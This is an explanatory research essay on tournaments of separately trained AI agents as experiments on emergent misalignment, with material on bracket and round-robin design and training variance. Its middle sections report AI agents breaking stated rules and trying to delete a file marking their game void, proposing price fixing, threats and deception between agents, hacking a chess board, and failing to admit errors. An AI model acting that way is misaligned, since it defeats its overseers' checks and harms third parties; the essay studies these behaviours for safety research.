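# Tournaments of independently trained AI agents as experiments on emergent behaviour and misalignment

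## The experiment and its basic terms

In a tournament of independently trained AI agents, researchers train many agents separately under one recipe, freeze them, and then have them play with or against one another in a controlled task. The matches can reveal behaviour that never appeared with an agent's own training partners. Researchers can then repeat the training to check whether the behaviour is typical of the recipe or an accident of one run. A behaviour is emergent if it arises from training or interaction without anyone programming or directly rewarding it. A behaviour is misaligned if it conflicts with what the designers intended, even if it raises the agent's score.

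### A game with ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple game that illustrates most of the basic terms. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten identical levers. They score 1 point if they pull the same lever and 0 otherwise. This score is the reward. A player's policy is its rule for acting, which formally assigns a probability to every available action given everything the player has observed so far. Players have nothing to observe in the lever game, so a policy is just ten probabilities that add up to 1. If one player pulls lever *i* with probability *pᵢ* and the other with probability *qᵢ*, their expected reward is the sum of *pᵢqᵢ* over the ten levers. Two strangers who choose uniformly at random have an expected reward of 10 × (1/10 × 1/10) = 0.1.

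Reinforcement learning improves on this by trial and error. After the players act, a learning algorithm shifts each player's policy towards the actions that earned more reward. Suppose the players happen to match on lever 4 early in training. Both then pull lever 4 a little more often, which makes further matches there more likely, until they pull only lever 4 and score the full point every time. This is an example of self-play, which means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with the partners it trained alongside. Lever 4 has become a convention, an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only with partners who share it.

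A second training run may settle on lever 7 because it began from a different random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws. A player from the first run and a player from the second would then score nothing together. Testing agents from separate runs together is called cross-play. If many runs are spread evenly over the ten levers, two agents from randomly chosen runs score 0.1 on average, the same as untrained strangers, even though every run has a perfect score in self-play.

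The same thing happens in games people actually play. Hanabi is a cooperative card game with a maximum of 25 points. Under one standard training method, Hu and colleagues found that agents averaged 23.97 with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 with partners from other runs. (Those runs differed in network design as well as in random seed, so chance alone does not account for the whole gap.)

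Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on a great deal of text and continues its training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. The examples can be chosen to make the model misbehave. For *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on financial questions paired with subtly risky advice, then asked them open-ended questions to see whether the misbehaviour had spread.

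### From recipe to tournament

A recipe is everything the researchers fix before training begins: the code, the starting network, the data or opponents, the reward and the amount of computation. A training run is one complete execution of the recipe and produces one agent or one team. The recipe includes the amount of computation because agents trained for different lengths of time can play very differently, for reasons that have little to do with chance. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026) presents a combat game for teams of five. Its strongest learned team lost to all three scripted opponents after 40 million game steps and won 579 of 600 games against them after 250 million.

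The agents are then trained without contact with each other, because agents that practise together can come to share conventions, and a tournament among them would effectively be self-play.

When a run ends, the researchers freeze its agent so that it stops learning. A frozen agent or team in a tournament is called an entrant. Language-model agents may also keep notes, so freezing the network is not enough. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) gave seven models a notebook at the poker table and tested the effect of carrying over notes from an earlier session. GPT-5.4's result rose by about 115 chips a session, and Kimi K2's fell by about 109. With ten paired sessions for each model, neither change was clearly distinguishable from chance, but such effects would be a problem if they built up unnoticed over a tournament. In the paper's main tournament, every session began with an empty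 notebook.

The entrants then play matches, either in a bracket, where the loser of each match is eliminated, or in a round robin, where every entrant plays every other. The task should be of a kind the entrants know, but they should not have practised the specific version used in the matches. The game of Hawili and colleagues has 52 maps, of which 42 are for training, five for choosing between versions and five for the final test. In its tournament games, the two teams have identical line-ups and swap ends.

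The researchers also log what the entrants do, because results alone reveal too little about their conduct. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) built a game that shows why. Four agents choose among four rooms. Three hold food, worth 2 points to an agent that has the room to itself, and any agent that enters the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. One agent knows which room is which. It can collect its 2 points by warning the others and agreeing on who goes where, or by keeping quiet while a rival walks into the death room. Its final score can be the same either way, so researchers need the record of messages and moves to tell the two apart. The game's software stores each message and move with a time stamp.

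Finally, the researchers train new entrants using the same recipe but new random seeds and run the tournament again, because replaying the old matches would provide more data only about the old entrants.

### Separate runs, copies and samples

A tournament can easily have many players but very few training runs. In one part of their study, Casey and colleagues used three instances of Gemma 4 31B as the uninformed agents, so three players came from a single training run. Repeated answers from one model are even further removed from separate training runs. The procedure in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* draws 1,000 responses to each question from a model. This gives a precise estimate of how often that model misbehaves, but it doesn't show whether a second fine-tuning run on the same data would have produced a model that misbehaves as often.

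"Seed" and "run" can refer either to one of several games between the same players or to one of several trainings of the same recipe. Only repeated trainings provide evidence about the recipe. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), a prisoner's dilemma tournament, each pairing uses 20 random seeds, which are 20 repeated games between the same two players. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), ten seeds are ten trainings of one recipe, and the resulting agents beat a random player in between 55.7% and 93.9% of games.

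Separate training runs are expensive, so experiments seldom include many. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes language models trained by reinforcement learning in social games. In one game, two of eight seeds ended up earning what agents earn when they always defect, while the rest learned to do better. With so few seeds, the 95% interval for the training recipe's true rate of this outcome runs from about 7% to 59%. The paper also links the poor seeds to a numerical mismatch in training that degraded the agents' language, so their low earnings may reflect this fault more than learned greed.

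A fuller design might be a hypothetical tournament of 64 entrants, trained using one recipe, 8 random seeds and 4 data subsets. A data subset is the part of the examples, maps or opponents on which one run trains. The researchers train every combination of seed and subset twice, which gives 8 × 4 × 2 = 64 entrants. The two runs in each pair share code, data and random seed but can still produce different results, which is called nondeterministic training.

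Suppose that 16 of the 64 entrants sabotage their teammates. Each data subset is used to train 16 entrants, so if the saboteurs are exactly the entrants trained on one subset, the data would be the suspected cause. Any two seeds also produce 16 entrants between them, so if the saboteurs are exactly those, the seeds would be suspected instead. The saboteurs may also be scattered, with one entrant sabotaging while its repeat, trained with the same seed and data, behaves well. In that case, neither the seed nor the data is enough to explain the sabotage. Playing more games would measure each entrant's behaviour more precisely, but it would not increase the number of entrants.

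### What counts as misaligned in a contest

Contest designers intend much behaviour that would be alarming elsewhere. Poker players are supposed to bluff. Singla and colleagues score bluffing as one of nine skills, and a model earns credit when it deliberately bets aggressively on weak cards and the bluff succeeds. Defecting is one of the two moves allowed in a prisoner's dilemma. A workable criterion for misalignment excludes such intended behaviour and covers conduct outside the task: breaking a stated rule, harming a third party, or sabotaging a teammate.

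Rule-breaking is the easiest to judge. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent told to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle by hand, without scripting. It wrote a script that generated all 255 moves. When the puzzle software detected this and left a file marking the game as void, the agent tried to delete the file.

Harm to third parties takes more care to identify, because the players may be getting on well with each other while it happens. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied language models that ran rival vending-machine businesses and emailed one another. Under their codebook, they never flagged an agent for cutting or raising its own prices, since that is ordinary competition, and they treated pooled purchasing from suppliers as neutral. They did flag proposals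 to fix retail prices, which harm customers, along with threats, manipulation and false factual claims. They judged each email by what it proposed, whether or not anyone acted on it. By this standard, 12.6% of 2,583 emails were misaligned. The agents' instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited such conduct, so checking for broken rules would have caught none of these emails, and the researchers drew on competition law for their categories instead.

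Gaps in the rules also make behaviour difficult to classify. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a resource game in which agents declare whom they will attack next. Some agents had explicit permission to lie, and others made false declarations without it. It's hard to call those unpermitted declarations misaligned or legitimate without deciding what a declaration is for. If it is a move in the game, like a bet, then a false one is a legitimate bluff.

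Sabotage of a teammate is probably the hardest of the three to identify, because incompetence and clashing conventions look the same from outside. In one Hanabi pairing from Hu and colleagues, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second". A spectator would see one player steering the other into a mistake, although each was following the conventions it had learned for cooperating. A claim of sabotage should therefore be supported by logs showing that the entrant plays properly with its own training partners and, preferably, that it gains from the teammate's failure.

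A tournament's scoring can also cause the behaviour that is later judged misaligned. If prizes depend on rank, an entrant gains when a rival does badly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which players occasionally get the chance to inflict a large loss on someone else without losing anything themselves. An agent trained to finish first will take that chance. Whether this is misaligned depends on whether the designers wanted high scores or high placings, and they should decide which before they check which agents did it.

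### Why the criterion comes first

A tournament produces so many logs that something in them will look sinister. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with the attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, where researchers relied on striking anecdotes and a "know-it-when-you-see-it" standard. One study they discuss had models play chess against a strong engine. Its definition of a "hack" reasonably included rewriting the board, but it also included moves that were merely unexpected, on the theory that the agent might be trying to confuse the engine, so a bad move could count as a hack too.

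The measured rate of deception depends heavily on how it is defined. Casey and colleagues count an informed agent as deceptive even if it only withholds what it knows, and by that definition deception occurred in 73% of 392 games. Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 both scored 100%. Without the category for staying silent or going along with a plan that puts another agent in the death room, Grok 4.6 falls to 31%, while Claude Opus 5, which usually proposed the death room to someone else, stays at 90% or above. Outright false statements about a room or about the agent's own knowledge were the deciding category in only one game. A researcher who chose among these definitions after the games could therefore report very different rates. Casey and colleagues published the categories separately, and the judges who labelled the messages did not know the players' roles or how the game had ended.

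Researchers who fix the criterion early can't include behaviour that nobody has imagined, and emergent behaviour is often of that kind. Retraining lets them read the logs of the first 64 entrants freely, define whatever behaviour they find, and then count it in 64 new entrants trained from fresh seeds. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One such call could be cheating or a mistake, and only a pattern of calls can show which.

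### The evidence available

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run this whole procedure to study misaligned behaviour. The closest is the tournament by Hawili and colleagues, which retrains every submission with the same amount of computation, runs a round robin and records up to 11,192 measurements per game. The full procedure calls for many runs of one recipe, but this tournament's entrants are competing methods, and its measurements concern skill and teamwork rather than misalignment.

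The rest of the evidence comes from separate lines of work that each cover only part of the experiment. Tournament theory can be used to calculate how much a given format can reveal. Studies of repeated training, such as *Territory Paint Wars*, measure how far runs of the same recipe diverge, and contests between trained teams show which strategies competition produces. Rematching experiments like the Hanabi one put separately trained agents together but usually record only the score. Work on repeated fine-tuning examines misalignment directly, mostly by questioning models one at a time. Tournaments of released models, including the vending-machine businesses, do assess conduct between agents, but each model is a single result of its developer's training recipe.

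Collections of striking cases can show that an agent is capable of a behaviour, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would occur. Turtayev and colleagues, for example, gave awards to nine of the 295 submissions they received. Their published criteria included "viral potential", and contributors could refine a scenario until it met the criteria.

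## What brackets and other tournament formats can reveal

The format of a tournament determines which entrants meet, and so which behaviour researchers can see. *Tournament design* (Devriesere, Csató and Goossens, 2024) reviews research on sports competitions and distinguishes three basic formats: the bracket (also called a knockout), the round robin and the Swiss tournament. In a Swiss tournament, everyone plays a fixed number of rounds, and in each round the organisers pair entrants with similar scores so far.

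A bracket with 64 entrants takes 63 matches, because each match removes one entrant until one is left. Half the entrants play only once. A six-round Swiss tournament takes 192 matches, and a round robin takes 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016.

### Finding the best entrant

Suppose one entrant wins each game with probability 0.75 and must win six matches in a row to win the bracket. If each match is a single game, it wins the bracket with probability 0.75⁶, or about 18%. If each match is best of three games, it wins a match with probability 0.75² + 2 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.844, and the bracket with probability 0.844⁶, or about 36%. So even with longer matches, an entrant that is clearly the best fails to win the bracket about 64% of the time.

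The 18% can also be too high. Adler, Cao and colleagues (2016) proved in *Random Knockout Tournaments* that an entrant with an average chance of 0.75 against a randomly chosen opponent has at most a 0.75⁶ chance of winning six rounds, because the opponents who survive into later rounds tend to be stronger than average. Their proof assumes a random draw and a fixed strength *v* for each entrant, so that entrant *i* beats entrant *j* with probability *vᵢ*/(*vᵢ* + *vⱼ*).

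If one entrant has a strength of 3 and the other 63 have a strength of 1, a single round robin would put the strong entrant first about 95% of the time, since it would win about 47 matches on average and each of the others about 31. But the round robin uses 32 times as many games as a bracket of single games. If the bracket used about as many games, by making every match best of 31, the strong entrant would win it about 99% of the time. A bracket with long matches can therefore be a very good way to pick a champion.

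A knockout is much worse at ranking everyone else than at finding the winner. Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2022), in *The efficacy of tournament designs*, simulated tournaments of 32 players whose true strengths they knew, and counted inversions, or pairs in which the weaker player finished above the stronger. Eliminated players kept playing for the lower places, so a knockout took 80 matches, the same as five Swiss rounds. The Swiss tournament produced fewer inversions 56% of the time when the strengths came from a chess World Cup, and 94% of the time when the strengths were most unequal. Playing every knockout match three times reduced inversions by less than 8%, because the extra games only compared pairs that had already met. The knockout was still good at selecting the winner when strengths were very unequal.

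### Searching for behaviour

A study of misaligned behaviour needs entrants to get into situations where the behaviour shows, but it may not need a champion. Suppose each of the 64 entrants has a 5% chance of carrying a trait that doesn't affect who wins and appears only when two carriers meet. Any one match then has a 0.05², or 1 in 400, chance of pairing two carriers.

| Format | Matches | Matches per entrant | Expected meetings of two carriers |
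|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | 63 | 1 to 6 | 0.16 |
| Swiss, six rounds | 192 | 6 | 0.48 |
| Round robin | 2,016 | 63 | 5.0 |

A round robin would include at least one match between two carriers about 84% of the time, missing only when the field had fewer than two carriers. A bracket would include one at most 16% of the time. A single round-robin match is no more likely to pair two carriers than a single bracket match, but a round robin has many more matches and never repeats a pair.

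With more than two players per game, a tournament needs fewer games to bring every pair of agents together. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Kaggle Game Arena, a platform on which language models play one another. One of its games is Werewolf, in which eight players talk and vote to find the two secret "werewolves" among them. Each eight-player game contains 28 pairs, and a known combinatorial design arranges 64 entrants into 72 such games so that every pair meets exactly once. That is only nine more than the 63 matches in a 64-entrant bracket. However, each pair always plays alongside six others, which makes it harder to tell which player provoked a given behaviour.

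Some behaviour can appear with any partner but rarely does. If an agent shows such behaviour in one match out of ten, a round robin has a 99.9% chance of exposing it. A bracket has only an 18% chance, because the average entrant plays about two matches.

The later rounds of a bracket also show only the behaviour of winners. If 5% of the field carries a trait and carriers win 60% of their matches, they will make up about 12% of the finalists, but if they win 40%, they will make up less than 2%. A researcher who watched only the final rounds could therefore misjudge how common a trait is in the field because of its effect on winning. An entrant that sabotages its own teammates will probably lose early, while one that has found a way to break the rules that helps it win may appear repeatedly.

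Swiss tournaments don't eliminate anyone, but after the first rounds entrants mostly meet others of similar strength. If agents that share a trait have similar scores, they will meet more often than under random pairing. This helps a search for what happens when they meet, but biases any estimate of how common their meetings are. Behaviour that a strong entrant shows only towards a weak one, such as bullying, becomes harder to find.

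### Placement and cycles

Organisers often place entrants in a bracket by expected strength so the favourites don't eliminate each other early. For eight entrants ranked 1 to 8, Devriesere and colleagues give the standard first round as 1 against 8, 4 against 5, 2 against 7 and 3 against 6. Entrants 1 and 2 can then meet only in the final.

Sziklai and colleagues found that seeding improved their accuracy measures by up to 10% when the organisers knew the true ranking, but by at most 3% when they had to rely on realistic past ratings. Seeding may harm a behavioural study, because the weakest entrants play their only match against the strongest. A random draw is safer for estimating how often a behaviour occurs.

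Placement matters more when results are cyclic, as when A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Suppose each of these wins has probability 0.75, and a fourth entrant, D, always loses. If A draws D in the first round, A wins the bracket with probability 0.625, and B and C each win with probability 0.1875. If B draws D instead, B wins with probability 0.625, so the draw determines the likely champion even though A, B and C are equally good.

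A knockout can't reveal a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because the first match among the three eliminates one of them before all three pairs have met. A round robin can, but each pair must play repeated games to separate real cycles from chance ones. If 64 identical entrants played one game per pair and every game were a coin toss, about a quarter of the 41,664 possible trios would look cyclic. A real cycle suggests that an entrant wins by exploiting something specific in another's play, not simply by being stronger.

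Sziklai and colleagues assumed no cycles, so their ranking of formats may not hold for fields of trained agents where cycles are common.

### What a rating can and cannot express

The strengths in the proof by Adler and colleagues are an example of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entrant one number and predicts every match from the ratio of two numbers. Elo ratings express the same idea on a different scale. An entrant with rating *Rᵢ* has an expected score against one with rating *Rⱼ* of

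1 / (1 + 10^((*Rⱼ* − *Rᵢ*)/400)).

A lead of 191 points corresponds to an expected score of 75%. The traditional Elo method updates ratings after every match by adding *K*(*S* − *μ*), where *S* is the actual score, *μ* the expected score, and *K* a constant that limits the size of the update. With *K* = 20, a favourite expected to score 75% gains 5 points for a win and loses 15 for a defeat. Updating after every match suits human players, whose strength changes over time. For frozen entrants, it makes more sense to fit the Bradley–Terry model to all their results at once, so that the order of the matches has no effect.

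Fitting strengths to match results breaks down for a bracket with single-game matches. The champion has no defeats, so its best-fitting strength is infinite, and every first-round loser's is zero. Statisticians can add a penalty that keeps the estimates finite, but the estimates then depend heavily on the penalty.

The model also cannot represent cycles. In the example with A, B and C, it gives all three the same rating and predicts an even match for each pair, though the true odds in each pairing are 75 to 25.

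Ratings can greatly reduce the number of matches a tournament needs. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler for Game Arena that repeatedly fits a Bradley–Terry model and calculates its confidence about which of two models is stronger. Once that confidence passes 95%, the scheduler reduces the number of further matches for the pair, towards zero as the confidence approaches certainty. Across the platform's eight two-player games, this eliminated 61.9% of the planned matches. The rule is sensible for ranking but risky for studying conduct, because it cuts matches between lopsided pairs first, and it can be clear which model is stronger long before anyone knows how it treats the weaker one.

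### Who enters

An entrant's score depends on the rest of the field. In the best-known illustration, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two round robins around 1980 for programs playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won both tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

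Axelrod's later analysis showed how much a program's ranking depended on which others had entered. A program that defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, making it more forgiving than the winner, would have won the first tournament if someone had submitted it, but it finished 24th when it was entered in the second.

Replacing one entrant can change who wins a tournament. Suppose eight programs play 200 rounds against each other. One always defects, five play tit for tat, and two always cooperate. Each tit-for-tat program scores 3,799, each unconditional cooperator scores 3,600, and the defector comes last with 3,020. If a third unconditional cooperator replaces one of the tit-for-tat programs, the remaining tit-for-tat programs still score 3,799, but the defector scores 3,816 and wins.

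The same eight programs also show how changing the format can change the winner. Tit for tat never outscores its opponent. It loses to the defector 199 to 204, because the defector exploits it once and then both defect for the remaining 199 rounds. In a bracket where the higher scorer advances, the defector would win every match in either of the two fields. Tit for tat wins round robins by scoring well in many matches that it draws or narrowly loses, and a knockout discards those scores.

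When agents are trained independently, the training recipe determines what kinds of opponents each one faces. A new data subset that produces more trusting agents could move an exploitative entrant up the table even if that entrant hasn't changed. Researchers should therefore publish the result for every pair, not just each agent's final score, so that others can recalculate the totals for a different mix of opponents.

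### A chess bracket beside a full ranking

In August 2025, Kaggle and Google DeepMind opened Game Arena with a chess bracket for eight language models. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* presented the bracket as an exhibition and said an all-play-all system would determine the final ranking.

Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, beating xAI's Grok 4 in the final. Chessdom's *Grok vs o3 Open AI is the final of Kaggle Arena* reports that Grok 4 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro 3–2 in the semifinal after an "Armageddon" game, a tie-break in which a draw counts as a win for Black. A different result in that game would have put Gemini in the final.

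Spectators' impressions changed just as quickly. BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* quotes a Chess.com writer who had thought Grok 4 was by far the strongest player until the last day, when it repeatedly lost its queen.

The full ranking used at least 40 games for each pair of models, fewer than the hundred or more that Google had announced. Each model played at least 280 games, compared with the 12 that o3 played in the bracket. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) gives estimated human-equivalent ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. If these ratings are accurate, the 291-point gap implies that o3 should score about 84% against Grok 4, so a 4–0 final was not very surprising.

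In this case the bracket and the ranking agreed about the two finalists. This supports brackets less than it seems to, because the gap between the finalists was wide and the two results were not independent. Google said it had selected the exhibition matches from the larger set of games.

Ratings are easy to misread because only the differences between them have meaning in the Bradley–Terry model. For their 2026 ranking, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues changed the scale by setting the lowest-rated model to zero. As a result, o3 (1009) and Grok 4 (773) have much lower ratings than before, but the gap between them is 236 points, fairly close to the earlier 291. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the new list with 1325.

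A bracket can still suggest what to look for. The Spectator's *LLM chess* reported that the models' openings often made sense, presumably because the models had memorised them, but that serious errors came later. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues examined a similar pattern in a full round robin of newer models, with 40 games per pair. They used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate each side's winning chances move by move, and found that the models were roughly level early on but far apart by the middle game.

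Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say they use brackets for public communication and base all their analysis on round robins. The organisers used the two formats in the same way when they added poker. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced a live knockout for the top eight models on the poker leaderboard, with the full leaderboard to follow. In the technical report's round robin, each pair of models played 20,000 hands because poker involves so much luck. These were 10,000 deals, each played twice with the cards and seats exchanged, so that neither model could benefit from being dealt better cards.

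### A bracket inside training

The most favourable result for brackets comes from a different use, setting rewards during training. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on open-ended tasks, such as planning a trip, that have no single correct answer. The model produced eight attempts at each request. A second language model compared the attempts in pairs, and the final ranking determined each attempt's reward.

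Ranking eight attempts by round robin takes 28 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also tried a seeded bracket, which takes 14. The first seven compare each of the other attempts with a reference attempt, and the scores determine the seeding. The model produces the reference attempt by always choosing its most probable next word. The bracket takes the remaining seven comparisons.

After training with the bracket, the model's travel plans had an average win rate of 32.5% against a fixed set of baseline plans, up from 16.4% before training. Training with the round robin gave 32.9%. Double elimination, where an attempt is out after two defeats, gave 30.2%, and a Swiss format gave 28.3%.

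This seems to contradict Sziklai and colleagues, who found Swiss tournaments more accurate, but the two studies set up their brackets very differently. Zhang and colleagues spent half of their comparisons on placement, so every attempt had been compared with a common reference before the knockout began, while the double-elimination format started from a random draw. They also measured the quality of the trained model, which is only indirect evidence of how accurate the rankings were. The bracket beat the round robin on two of the five kinds of travel task, and their table gives one figure per format, with no spread across repeated training runs, so a difference of 0.4 points is probably too small to interpret.

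The eight contestants were also outputs of one model at one point in its training. The result supports brackets as an efficient way to sort attempts, but it does not show how separately trained entrants differ.

### Rewards for rank

Prizes for rank can give entrants a motive to harm rivals, as in the earlier example of an entrant that could inflict a large loss without lowering its own score. The Cooperative AI Foundation adds that an entrant may give up a little of its own score to inflict such a loss. Rank prizes also favour gambling. A strategy that scores 100 one time in ten and otherwise 0 may occasionally win first prize, while one that reliably scores 90 and finishes in the middle never does.

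Entrants whose weights are frozen can't learn spite during the tournament. Rank can affect their behaviour only if their training rewarded it, or if they are language models and someone tells them that finishing first matters. The incentive for spite shrinks as the field grows, because a random opponent is less likely to be a close rival. But if only two entrants have a real chance of winning, the match between them is zero-sum.

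To remedy this, the foundation proposes randomly splitting the entrants into two groups. Everyone in group A plays everyone in group B, but the organisers rank each entrant only against its own group, so no entrant can overtake an opponent by harming it. With 64 entrants, this takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 matches, and each entrant meets 32 opponents instead of the 63 it would meet in a round robin. This gives less information about each entrant. In the earlier example of the 5% trait, the expected number of meetings between carriers falls from 5.0 to 2.6.

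The remedy can also fail if outside developers submit the entrants, because anyone can restore the old incentive by merging the two rankings into one table and giving prestige to whoever tops it. This risk is smaller when researchers train every entrant themselves.

In a bracket, every opponent is a direct rival. Even in a game where both players could do well, all that counts is which of them advances. Bracket results are therefore poor evidence about whether agents would cooperate when nobody has to be eliminated.

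### When to use a bracket

A bracket is a good choice when researchers want to find one strong entrant, matches are expensive, and each match can be long enough to limit the effect of luck. It also suits a public demonstration. A round robin is a better starting point for finding out how common a behaviour is or which pairs of entrants produce it.

If a full round robin would take too many matches, researchers can run part of one. In the incomplete round robins that Devriesere and colleagues describe, each team plays the same small number of opponents. With 64 entrants and eight randomly chosen opponents each, this takes 256 matches, and no entrant is eliminated after a single game.

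Once the round robin is complete, researchers can draw up thousands of random brackets and fill them in from the stored results with little extra computation, because the entrants are frozen. This shows how often each entrant would win and how much depends on the draw. Researchers need to play a live bracket only if elimination itself might change the entrants' behaviour. For example, a language model told that a defeat will eliminate it may cheat in a match it would otherwise play fairly. To test this, researchers could have the same pairs play the same game twice, once with elimination at stake and once without.

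## Separating the effects of seeds, data and nondeterministic training

Two training runs of the same recipe can differ in their random seeds, their data, and tiny rounding errors that seeds don't control. Researchers have to vary these three things separately to find out why one entrant sabotages its teammates and another doesn't.

### What a random seed controls

A program draws its "random" numbers from a generator, a formula that computes each number from the previous one. The seed is the starting point, so the same seed always produces the same sequence. Training uses the sequence for several unrelated purposes. It sets the network's initial weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the order of the training examples. In reinforcement learning, it also determines exploration (which actions an agent happens to try) and the chance events of the game, such as the cards each player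 gets.

Many programs use one seed for all their randomness. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), an audit of whether memory helps agents in small grid worlds, the training seed fixes the initial weights, the order of the maps and the sampling of actions. Changing that seed shows how much runs differ, but not which of the three causes the difference. Separating their effects requires a seed for each. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) describe a procedure for this, which is to train 100 networks, each with a different value of one seed and the same values of the others, and measure how much the networks differ.

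Setting the seeds separately also makes researchers less likely to leave the data order fixed by accident. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, reports results for groups of three seeds, but the seed was never passed to the software that shuffles the data. All three runs in each group therefore used the same data order, so the published spread leaves out the effect of varying it, as noted in the paper's appendix.

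Summers and Dinneen trained small networks to sort images into ten categories and found that results varied by about the same amount whichever source of randomness they changed. When only the initial weights varied, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points, and two networks disagreed on 10.7% of test images on average. When only the order of the data varied, the figures were 0.25 points and 10.6%. When every source varied at once, they were 0.26 points and 10.7%.

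The sources of variation don't combine as independent errors would. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found much the same in small language models. The standard deviation of the final loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Independent errors would have combined to about 0.0105. These estimates are rough because each condition had only five models.

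Varying one source of randomness does not always produce as much variation as varying all of them. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that it did after full-length training, but that after a single pass through the data it produced 25–40% less variation than varying all three. For the image generators in *The FID Lottery* (2026), varying only the random noise used in training produced 77% of the full spread in image quality, compared with 67% for the initial weights and 51% for the data order.

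### What a data subset changes

Shuffling changes the order of the training examples, while using a different data subset changes which examples are included. An agent that never trains against an opponent that retaliates has no way to learn that exploitation can backfire, whatever its seed. A subset can therefore shift the behaviour of every run trained on it in the same direction, which shuffling has no obvious way of doing.

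Measurements mostly show that data matters more than seeds. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) randomised each source of variation 200 times and found that resampling the training data caused the most variation. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) crossed three independent draws of data with eight training seeds for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and the rest came from the draw of data and from differences between runs that neither factor explained. Three draws are very few for estimating a variance, so the exact split between those two is uncertain.

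An agent that learns by playing produces part of its own training data. Agents in two runs with the same maps and opponents can act differently in the first minutes of training, and from then on they learn from different games.

### Why identical runs diverge

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8 rounds to 101.

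Real hardware keeps more digits, but it adds huge quantities of numbers. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of small units that work in parallel, and some software adds the partial results in whatever order they arrive. That order depends on timing, which can vary between runs even with the same code, data and seeds. Summers and Dinneen point out that researchers can't control this source of variation with a seed and can only switch it off.

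*Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of nondeterministic hardware and software by training a standard image classifier repeatedly with all seeds fixed. The resulting networks disagreed on 14.68% of test images. When the researchers instead made the hardware and software deterministic and varied the seeds, the networks disagreed on 14.89%. These disagreements barely showed in overall accuracy, which had a standard deviation of only 0.05 percentage points with the seeds fixed and 0.10 with the seeds varying.

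Rounding errors have such large effects because training amplifies them. Summers and Dinneen trained one network twice, and in the second run changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the data, one network had an accuracy of 41% and the other 31%, though both ended at about 90%. When they repeated this with many networks, the tiny change produced roughly as much variation as any other source. The sources probably have such similar effects because anything that alters the weights at all sets off the same instability.

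Fixing the order of arithmetic doesn't entirely separate the effects of rounding from those of seeds. Google's TPU chips are designed to be deterministic, but shuffling the training examples still changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Zhuang and colleagues put the whole training set into one batch, where the order of the examples makes no mathematical difference, and the networks still ended up different from one another.

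### Conduct can vary more than skill

Image classifiers are very different from agents that cheat or sabotage. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studied a closer case, whether a language model admits that it has failed. In the main task, the model must combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, using each number exactly once. The researchers started with a model that already reported some of its failures, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward for solving the task and none for honesty about failing.

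Across 20 runs of this recipe, the model solved 34% to 49% of the problems and admitted 26% to 90% of its failures.

The researchers then fixed the seed and the data and changed only how the hardware split each batch of examples. With exact arithmetic, this change would have had no effect. Across six such configurations, the models solved between 33% and 46% of the problems and admitted between 19% and 85% of their failures. Repeating a single configuration gave the same result to the last bit in all five attempts. Differences in rounding alone can therefore produce about as wide a range of behaviour as a full set of new seeds.

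The differences can also arise late. Feng and colleagues saved a model halfway through training and continued from that state ten times, changing only the remaining random draws. The ten resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. This was the most extreme of eight such tests, and the median standard deviation was 10 percentage points.

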